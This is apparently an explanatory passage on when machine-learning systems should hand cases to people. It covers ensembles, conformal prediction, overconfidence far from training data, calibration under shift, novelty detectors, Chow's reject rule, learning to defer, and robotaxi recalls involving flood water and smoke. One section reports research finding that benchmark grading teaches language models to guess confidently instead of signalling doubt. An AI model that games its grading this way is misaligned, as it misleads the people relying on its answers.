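An ensemble can help distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. It consists of several models trained on the same data from different random starting parameters, and its output is the average of their probabilities. If four models each give "normal" a probability of 50%, their matching outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. The average is also 50% if two models give "normal" 99% and the other two give it 1%, but then each model's confidence is high and their predictions conflict, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

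Entropy puts numbers on this. It measures how undecided a set of probabilities is, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even split between two classes, and it divides as follows:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + disagreement

In both examples the entropy of the average is 1 bit. When all four models give 50%, their individual entropies also average 1 bit, and disagreement is zero. When they split into two opposing groups, their individual entropies average 0.08 bits, and disagreement makes up the remaining 0.92. A designer could send a case to a person whenever disagreement is large.

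An ensemble has to run every input through every model, which takes more computation, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five models give most of the benefit. A more serious problem is that the models share their training data and may therefore share its gaps, as with the unanimous forecasts that Hurricane Lee would weaken. So although disagreement among the models is good evidence that a prediction is unreliable, agreement is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

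### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a hospital has 99 past mammograms with known diagnoses that its model did not train on. For each, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a high number means the model did badly. It sorts the 99 numbers and calls the 90th smallest q. For a new exam, the set includes every class for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most q.

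The correct class will then be in the set at least 90% of the time. If the new exam comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than q. In general, for n past cases and an error rate of α, the method takes the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The argument does not depend on the model being any good, since a bad model simply produces larger sets. A set with one class in it can let the machine act, while a set with two classes, or none, can go to a person. (Statisticians call the 90% "coverage", which is a different thing from the share of cases a system decides without a person.)

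The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the past cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new kind of event violates this assumption. If a detector develops a fault that none of the 99 past exams shows, the new exam's number is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the right answer may be missing from the set far more than 10% of the time.

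Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If 1% of exams come from an unusual type of machine, the method could fail on all of them and still stay within its 10% error allowance.

### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for a large family of networks, softmax confidence approaches 1 as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction. A ReLU is a component that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Networks that combine ReLUs with weighted sums divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

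Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number and have no dents, the line crosses only so many boundaries and then stays in one region for good. From there on, the logit of class k is

z_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for that class and a_k is the constant. The gap between the top two logits now grows in proportion to α. If the constants are zero and the logits at x are 2 and 1, then at 10x they are 20 and 10, and the confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. The network has learned nothing more about the input. It has only extended a straight line that fitted its training data.

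Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. A temperature of 10 would bring the confidence at 10x back to 0.73, but at 100x the logits would be 200 and 100 and the confidence would be 0.99995 again. Hein and colleagues note that rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold does not help either, since these inputs will score above it.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, while the pixels of an image have a minimum and a maximum. It also doesn't cover the many current networks that contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. In experiments on four image datasets, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images, so they can be highly confident on meaningless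 images even when the pixel values are valid.

A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs from those classes and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of them. Despite this gap, a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the new photographs from the ten classes also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

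Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give equal probability to every class on noise images, including noise adjusted to provoke high confidence. The share of house numbers that passed fell from 78% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other kinds of object, the share only fell from 72% to 71%. Training on noise lowered confidence on images that look nothing like the network's training photographs, but barely lowered it on new objects photographed in the same style, which are closer to what a car might meet on a road.

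Other designs prevent excessive confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when no example is near. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that adding a class of a particular form also prevents arbitrarily high confidence. In ReLU networks, the added class outweighs all the original ones far from the data, much like the "none of the above" that Kroll and Berzins found missing from ordinary classifiers. But "far" in these proofs means numerically distant, and a picture of a flooded road may be numerically close to a picture of a wet one.

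### How calibration holds up under shift

Most unfamiliar inputs are less extreme than scaled-up noise. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two standard sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also corrupted a large table of advertising data from the company Criteo. Each figure below is the ECE that a quarter of the corrupted versions exceeded.

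| Data | Ordinary softmax | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted photographs, but its calibration error grew steadily with the strength of the distortion. Ensembles did best on distorted images, but on the advertising data both corrections were slightly worse than no correction. In the hardest test, classifiers learned to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA and then received a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with ensembles, the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

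Those models are now old, and some newer ones behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image models with three more recent ones on ImageNet and 97 altered versions of it. The recent models were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. As the images became more distorted, calibration got worse in the older models and improved in the recent ones.

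This improvement helps with handover less than it might seem. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to two errors that partly cancel. The model starts out underconfident, and unfamiliar images raise its confidence relative to its accuracy. Suppose a model is 77% confident and 86% accurate on familiar images, and distorting the images lowers its confidence to 73% and its accuracy to 75%. The model is now better calibrated, because the gap has shrunk from 9 points to 2, but its confidence fell by only 4 points while its accuracy fell by 11.

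Temperature scaling can then do harm, because it removes the initial underconfidence. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion. An engineer who checked only familiar data would have seen a clear improvement. The results also did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks (an older type of design) were the best calibrated, whether the networks themselves were recent or not.

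*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. The improvement came from pretraining rather than model size. Including some images from unrelated classes in the calibration data improved calibration further. Temperature scaling with these images gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of eight datasets.

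However, using a foundation model does not reliably solve this problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers, on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated disturbances such as cloud. They trained a small classifier on top of each encoder without changing the encoder itself. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite data and those pretrained on everyday photographs had almost identical ECEs in clear conditions, about 0.02. At the third grade of cloud, the satellite encoders were more overconfident even though they were made for this kind of image. Their ECE rose to 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the others.

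Lehmann and colleagues also tested handover by letting the models abstain when their confidence was low. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, but the models still answered nearly every input. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles compensated for the effects of the cloud. A third method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it in clear weather.

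The disturbances in this study were simulated, and a small classifier on a frozen encoder may well be less robust than a fully fine-tuned model. That may explain part of the contrast with the more hopeful results of 2025. Still, using such encoders this way is common. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that introduced models for satellite data and found that none reported a calibration measure, so someone choosing among those models for a confidence-triggered handover could have compared only their accuracy.

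### Detecting the unfamiliar directly

If the confidence score can't be trusted on unfamiliar inputs, a separate detector could check whether an input is unfamiliar and call a person if it is. There are four common kinds of detector, and each compares a different quantity with a threshold.

The simplest method for detecting unfamiliar inputs reuses the model's largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. It needs no additional training, but it has all the weaknesses described above.

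Energy detectors use the logits before softmax discards their overall size:

E(x) = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

A familiar input usually produces at least one large logit and therefore a low energy. Logits of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, and logits of 12 and 11 give −12.3, although the softmax confidence is 0.73 for both pairs. The energy detector can therefore distinguish a strong response to two classes from a weak response to both. But Hein and colleagues' argument still applies to it. If scaling an input raises its logits from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, its energy falls from −2.3 to −20, so the input looks more familiar even though it has become stranger.

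A third kind of detector measures distance in feature space. Before its last layer, a network represents each input as a list of numbers, called features, and inputs that the network treats alike end up close together. The detector measures how far a new input lies from the average of each class, or from its nearest training examples, and raises an alarm if the smallest distance is large. This works only if the features change when something important changes. Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud and other disturbances moved the features of satellite encoders less than those of the other encoders, while destroying as much of the information needed for the task. A distance detector built on those features would probably have been slow to raise an alarm.

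Density models take a more principled approach. They learn the probability distribution of the training inputs, regardless of class, and use it to compute how probable a new input is. An image of a kind absent from training should get a low probability, but the method can fail badly. In the 2019 paper *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. Hein and colleagues took this as a reason to change how classifiers train instead of adding a density model.

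This happens partly because house-number pictures have less varied pixel values, and such models tend to give smoother images higher probabilities. Models trained on house numbers, by contrast, correctly gave the photographs low probabilities. Density models can therefore detect some unfamiliar inputs, but low probability and unfamiliarity do not always go together. A later proposal compares the probabilities from two density models, one of which has learned mostly background statistics, so that effects such as smoothness partly cancel out.

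### What can be proved about detectors

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that in several broad settings no detection method can work in general, although a better detector might overcome each of these failures individually. This is because the training data contain only familiar inputs. Two different worlds could produce exactly the same training data, even if a certain unusual image is a rare member of a familiar class in one and belongs to something new in the other. A detector trained on those data has to treat the image the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

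Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be hard even when they never look like familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection is learnable in this easier case if and only if the detector can choose from every possible rule for classifying the inputs, except perhaps the rule that rejects everything. If any other rule is unavailable, there is some possible situation in which the detector needs it. For photographs, the number of possible rules is astronomically large.

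These worst-case results rule out a detector guaranteed to work for every kind of novelty, so they matter a great deal for black swans, about which designers can assume nothing. A detector could still work for a specific kind of novelty, such as smoke on roads or faulty X-ray machines, and a designer who can describe a grey swan well enough to simulate it is no longer facing the worst case.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of training data to be enough in every situation the theory allows, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount needed depend on the situation. Several of the negative results become positive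 under non-uniform learnability, which is the weaker requirement, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable. But developers who do not know which situation applies may also not know whether they have collected enough data.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when novel inputs are very rare. Suppose one input in 100,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs but raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 inputs, it will raise an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones (0.05 × 99,999), which is about 5,260 false alarms for each true one.

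Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides over half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). If one trip in 100,000 involved something novel, a detector with these error rates that classified each trip once would correctly flag about five trips a week and wrongly flag about 25,000. A detector that made a classification every second would have far more chances to be wrong.

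To make half of the alarms genuine, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from one familiar input in 20 to about one in 100,000. Published detectors usually have far higher false-alarm rates than that, and many catch less than the 95% of unfamiliar inputs assumed in the example. At the same false-alarm rate of 5%, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network caught 22% of house numbers. If house numbers turned up once in 100,000 images, the network would raise about 23,000 false alarms for each house number it caught.

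The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends mostly on how rare novelty is, which varies widely. For the delivery robot, whose next unplanned stop has a one in 200 chance of having a new cause, the same 95% detector would raise only about ten false alarms for each true one, which a person could probably tolerate. Detectors are therefore more practical in messy settings where new things happen all the time than in well-understood settings where novelty is very rare, even though people may be least likely to expect it there.

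Some false alarms are useful. The model may have been about to get an unusual input of a familiar kind wrong, in which case it was right to call a person. An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row, but consecutive camera frames are so alike that a detector that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next.

### Confidence in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it uses softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. This is an awkward measure of confidence because a model that is confident about the capital of Australia still divides the probability among different wordings, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Long answers also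 have lower probabilities than short ones, whether or not they are right. Token probabilities work better when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence. This works with any model, even one whose token probabilities are hidden from users. However, a statement like "90% sure" is also generated text. Training can make such statements accurate, but nothing in the architecture ties them to the probabilities the model used to write the answer.

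A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and use the largest group's share as the score. If seven answers out of ten are "Canberra" in some form, the score is 0.7. Grouping by meaning prevents different wordings of the same answer from counting as disagreement. The method also catches many invented details, because a made-up date, for example, will often change from one answer to the next. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and like agreement in an ensemble, the method does not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

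The training method also affects these scores. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, showed that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to calibrated after pretraining, but less so after the later training that made it a useful assistant.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes confident errors in large part to how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Tuning a model for such benchmarks teaches it to guess every time, as a student would in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

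Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. With a penalty of c points, a guess that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, so the benchmark rewards the model for using a threshold.

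They also explain why pretrained models would still make some errors under any grading scheme, using the same reasoning as the Good-Turing estimate. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data.

The argument about grading convincingly explains why a model that could have signalled doubt would answer anyway, and better grading should make such a model defer more often. But better grading would not necessarily enable the model to recognise an unfamiliar situation. A penalty for wrong answers teaches it to abstain when it estimates that its answer is unlikely to be correct. If that estimate is too high for something the training data never covered, the model will still answer.

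### Flood water and smoke

Two robotaxi recalls in 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the model's confidence was the problem. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, which publishes it.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after some drove onto flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." Floodwater from Salado Creek in San Antonio swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). On 4 April, crews had pulled another empty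 Waymo from high water in the same city.

According to the filing, the car detected the water, at least as a possibility, but slowed down instead of stopping. Better detection of unfamiliar conditions might therefore have made no difference. The car lacked a rule, or a learned response, that would make it stop or call for help when it detected water that might be too deep.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes on the day of the incident to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This remedy did not rely on the car's own assessment either. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

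Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles for a defect that looks more like a failure of recognition. The software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not yet marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed out, but only after it was already among the firefighters.

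Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records and released new software on 15 July. The recall came a week after the top US auto safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, as reported in Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

These documents establish what the vehicles did but contain no confidence scores. They therefore cannot show whether either car's confidence that the road ahead was safe was high, or was low but still above a threshold set too low for the car to respond. They also do not show whether flood water and smoke were missing from the training data. Both are well-known hazards, so for the companies they were grey swans at most.

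An earlier Zoox recall is more explicit. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane, when in fact it might stop. That description closely fits a silent failure, although the filing gives no number for the confidence. The collision also happened in an everyday situation that wasn't obviously novel.

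Waymo recalled its software again in July 2026 because cars could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which leaves the cause open. A more sensitive confidence score might help if the car fails to recognise the zone, but it would do little if the car recognises it and drives in anyway.

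## Setting the threshold and deciding which cases go to a person

The system hands a case to a person when its confidence score falls below a threshold, which someone has to choose. The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, what the person's time costs, and how often that person would also be wrong. Designers estimate all of these from past cases, so the threshold can be close to ideal for similar cases in the future but is closer to a guess for an event unlike any of them.

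### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an early researcher on machines that read printed characters, worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970 when such a machine should decline to answer. Set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a referral at d. If the model's most probable answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs 1 − p on average, while referring the case costs d. The system should therefore refer the case when

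1 − p > d

which puts the threshold at 1 − d.

Suppose an error costs 1,000 and a referral costs 50, in any currency. Then d is 50/1,000, or 0.05, and the threshold is 0.95. At a confidence of 0.90, acting would cost 100 on average, so it is worth paying 50 to ask a person. At 0.97, acting would cost 30 on average, so the machine should act.

This assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert errs in 3% of such cases, each referral also carries an expected error cost of 30, which raises its full cost to 80 and lowers the threshold to 0.92. In general, the threshold is 1 − d − e, where e is the expert's error rate. The relevant rate is for cases near the threshold, which are probably harder than average. If the expert got 20% of those wrong, the threshold would fall to 0.75.

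*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of a referral depends on the case, so a hospital could use a lower threshold at night, when waking a specialist costs more. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any measure of loss, with a case referred when the expected loss from the machine's answer is at least the cost of referring it.

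When different errors have different costs, a system needs more than one threshold. Let p now be the probability that a mammogram shows cancer. Suppose a missed cancer costs 10,000, a needless recall costs 200, and a radiologist's reading costs 20. Clearing the woman automatically costs 10,000p on average, which is below 20 only if p is under 0.2%. Recalling her automatically costs 200(1 − p) on average, which is below 20 only if p is over 90%. Cases in between should go to the radiologist. The simulated handover by Leibig and colleagues used two thresholds in this way.

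*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. In practice, the probabilities only have to be on the correct side of the threshold. In a two-class example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), with a referral cost of 0.2, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Errors that cross the threshold raise costs. If a model reports 0.97 for a group of cases but is right on only 90% of them, each case costs 100 on average when it could have cost 50.

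Miscalibration may also be worse for some classes than for others. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) summarises work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when probability estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

If a designer tries to guard against rare disasters by setting the cost of an error at 1,000,000, while a referral still costs 50, the threshold rises to 0.99995. Nearly every ordinary case would then go to a person. The enlarged input in the previous section would still pass, because the network's confidence was slightly above 0.99995 even though it had learned nothing new about that input.

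### Error against coverage

People often disagree about how much harm an error does, especially a missed cancer, so many designers begin with a curve of the system's error rate at each level of coverage. As *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* describes, they sort the test cases from most to least confident and calculate the error rate among the k most confident cases for every k. The area under this curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, and a smaller area means the confidence score better separates right answers from wrong ones.

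Suppose a model is wrong on 0.5% of its 6,000 most confident cases, 2% of the next 2,000, 7% of the next 1,000, 20% of the next 600 and 40% of the last 400. The table uses the costs from above, 1,000 for an error and 50 for a referral.

| Cases referred | Coverage | Machine errors | Error rate of the machine | Total cost if the expert is never wrong | Total cost if the expert errs in 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
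| 0 | 100% | 420 | 4.2% | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| 400 | 96% | 260 | 2.7% | 280,000 | 292,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 140 | 1.6% | 190,000 | 220,000 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 70 | 0.9% | 170,000 | 230,000 |
| 4,000 | 60% | 30 | 0.5% | 230,000 | 350,000 |

Referring 2,000 cases minimizes the total cost if the expert is perfect. If the expert errs in 3% of cases, the best number falls to 1,000, because leaving the next group to the machine, which errs in 7% of those cases, then costs less than referring them. Chow's thresholds of 0.95 and 0.92 lead to the same choices.

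The first referrals are the most useful. The first 400 remove 160 errors, or 0.4 each, while the last 2,000 in the table remove only 0.02 each. Chow proved more generally that the slope at any point on the curve of errors against referrals equals the cost of a referral, relative to the cost of an error, that would make that point the best choice. A manager who picks a point by eye has therefore assumed a relative cost, perhaps without noticing. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) applies Chow's result to measurements in quantum physics.

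A threshold can imply an odd-looking trade-off between referrals and errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested a model that sorts brain scans into four classes. The model withheld an answer if its highest probability was below 0.6 or if its entropy, the measure of indecision from the previous section, was above 1.0. A scan with a probability of 61% for one class and 39% for another would still have received an answer. Under Chow's rule, the 0.6 cutoff makes sense only if a referral is about 40% as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

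A hospital can also choose a point on the curve by setting a limit on the error rate. With a limit of 2%, the model in the table could decide 90% of cases by itself. Its overall error rate would be 1.6%, but it would be wrong on 7% of the 1,000 cases it was least confident about among those it decided.

Staffing may determine the threshold instead. If radiologists have time for only 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, coverage has to be 90% whatever the costs. But a system that always refers its least confident 10% will still refer only 10% in an emergency, even if half of the cases that day are strange.

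### Thresholds that do not travel

The curve is measured on one set of cases, and it can change a good deal when the same kind of image comes from different equipment. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a 2026 study of images from inside the throat and gut, a model ranked a random positive image above a random negative one 99.4% of the time on familiar images and 72.3% of the time after a shift in how the images were acquired. Average accuracy over all levels of coverage fell from 0.996 to 0.786. The confidence scores still identified doubtful cases far better than chance, so referral would have helped, but a threshold set on the familiar images would probably have let through many more errors than its designer expected.

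*Calibrated Selective Prediction Using Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical image triage. The system distinguished between cases well and its confidence was well calibrated on internal data, but its threshold worked poorly on external data. The study recommends recalibrating and validating the threshold at each site before use.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, using 39 months of follow-up to include cancers that screening had missed. The software found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and found that the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold. They could detect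 and correct this shift because it affected thousands of ordinary cases, whereas a single unusual case would not have shown up this way.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the expert as equally good at everything. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result "learning to defer". In their example, a model is poor at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

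The hardest case for the machine is therefore not always the best one to hand over. Take two skin lesions, with invented figures:

| | Machine is right | Doctor is right | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion without pigment | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Ordinary lesion | 90% | 98% | +8 points |

A threshold of 0.8 would refer only the first lesion, which is the wrong one. A threshold of 0.95 would refer both. Learning to defer would refer only the second, because if an error costs 1,000, a gain of 8 percentage points is worth 80, which is more than the 50 that the referral costs.

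Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the objective as the error rate of the whole system. Let y be the right answer, h(x) the machine's answer and m the expert's answer. The rejector r(x) is 0 if the machine decides and 1 if the expert does. Training then tries to minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Only the error of whoever decided the case counts. The best rule is to defer when the expert's probability of being right on this case is at least as high as the machine's. If the expert is equally reliable on every case, this becomes a fixed threshold again, as Madras and colleagues proved in their own version.

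The objective contains m, so it requires data on human decisions. A hospital with 100,000 scans and confirmed diagnoses can train a classifier, but those records do not show which scans a radiologist would have misread. The hospital also needs radiologists' readings of at least some of the scans. It needs to know only whether each reading was right, not which wrong answer the radiologist gave. Madras and colleagues suggest that the readings could come from many people instead of the person who will receive the referrals, since people tend to make similar mistakes.

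### How the system learns the expert's strengths

A count of errors changes only in whole numbers, so developers cannot minimise it by making small adjustments to a network. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth formula. Their network has one output for each class and an extra one that means "defer". For each training example, the score improves as the network gives a higher probability to the correct class and, if the expert was right, to "defer" as well.

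If the most likely class has a true probability of 0.6 and the expert is right 80% of the time on such cases, the ideal outputs are 0.6/1.8, or 0.33, for the class and 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, for "defer". The output for "defer" is larger, so the system hands the case to the expert. Comparing the outputs leads to the right decision, even though they are no longer ordinary class probabilities.

Training the classifier and the rejector together also helps when the model is too small to learn everything, because it can leave the cases that the expert handles well and use its capacity for the rest. A model that learns the task first and the handover second uses part of its capacity on cases it will later pass to the expert.

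Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using labels that crowdworkers had given to 10,000 of them. Their simulated expert answered like an average crowdworker and was right about 95.2% of the time overall, but only 91.0% of the time on cats. Their method had expert labels for only 5,000 images and estimated the rest. With it, the machine and expert together were right on 96.3% of images. A method that compared separately trained confidence scores for the machine and the expert reached 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. Mozannar and Sontag's method also deferred much more often, leaving the machine to handle 52% of images rather than 79%, and it would have looked less attractive if the comparison had penalized each referral.

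Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the classifier or the person alone, so testing the two separately is not enough. In an experiment on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system deferred by comparing confidence scores, the gap was 0.449.

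### Evidence from medicine

The best-known medical version is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC is added to an existing diagnostic model and uses past cases to find the scores at which clinicians were right more often than the model. It refers new cases with those scores to a clinician. On British breast screening records, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models.

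These results come from calculations on old records, so no clinician received a referral from CoDoC. CoDoC uses the score and not the image, so it can't distinguish an unfamiliar image with a confident score from a familiar image with the same score.

The German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues is much closer to real use, because 119 radiologists used the software during routine screening between July 2021 and February 2023. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, so the increase did not come from recalling more women. Of the women recalled, 17.9% had cancer in the AI group, compared with 14.9% in the other group.

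The study was not randomised, and the exams for which radiologists chose to use the software may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. It also tested AI support more than handover, because radiologists still read the exams that the software had marked as normal. It is good evidence that such software can work in everyday screening, but it could not show what happens when nobody checks the cases the software is confident about.

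### Experts who get tired

A system that has learned which cases an expert handles reliably may be out of date later the same day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. With a drop that large, a threshold based on the expert's average performance would be wrong for much of the day.

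Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule change over time. One version learns a separate rule for each position in a sequence of cases, such as the first or the thirtieth. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its decisions depend partly on whether the expert's most recent checked answer was right. Both versions send the expert more cases when the expert is accurate and fewer when accuracy drops.

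Their medical test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. They compared their method with ordinary learning to defer, which has no information about the time. They again measured how reliably the system ranks a positive image above a negative one, averaged over 14 findings such as fractures. Their method raised this score from 0.792 to 0.837 with a fatigue schedule from a general group of patients, and from 0.774 to 0.807 with one from an emergency department. The gains were largest for findings on which the classifier alone was weak.

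Mou and colleagues used a simulated radiologist in this test. They based it on a published study of how trainee radiologists' performance declines over the working day and partly recovers after a break, then exaggerated the decline to make differences between the methods clear. The simulated radiologist's accuracy depended only on the time, whereas a tired person may do worse mainly on difficult images. The experiment shows that the method can exploit a strong and regular pattern of fatigue, but the size of the improvement is a poor guide to what a hospital would gain.

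In a smaller test with real answers, Mou and colleagues replayed 200 answers from each of three crowdworkers who had labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. The system's accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the 0.8-point gain could have been due to chance.

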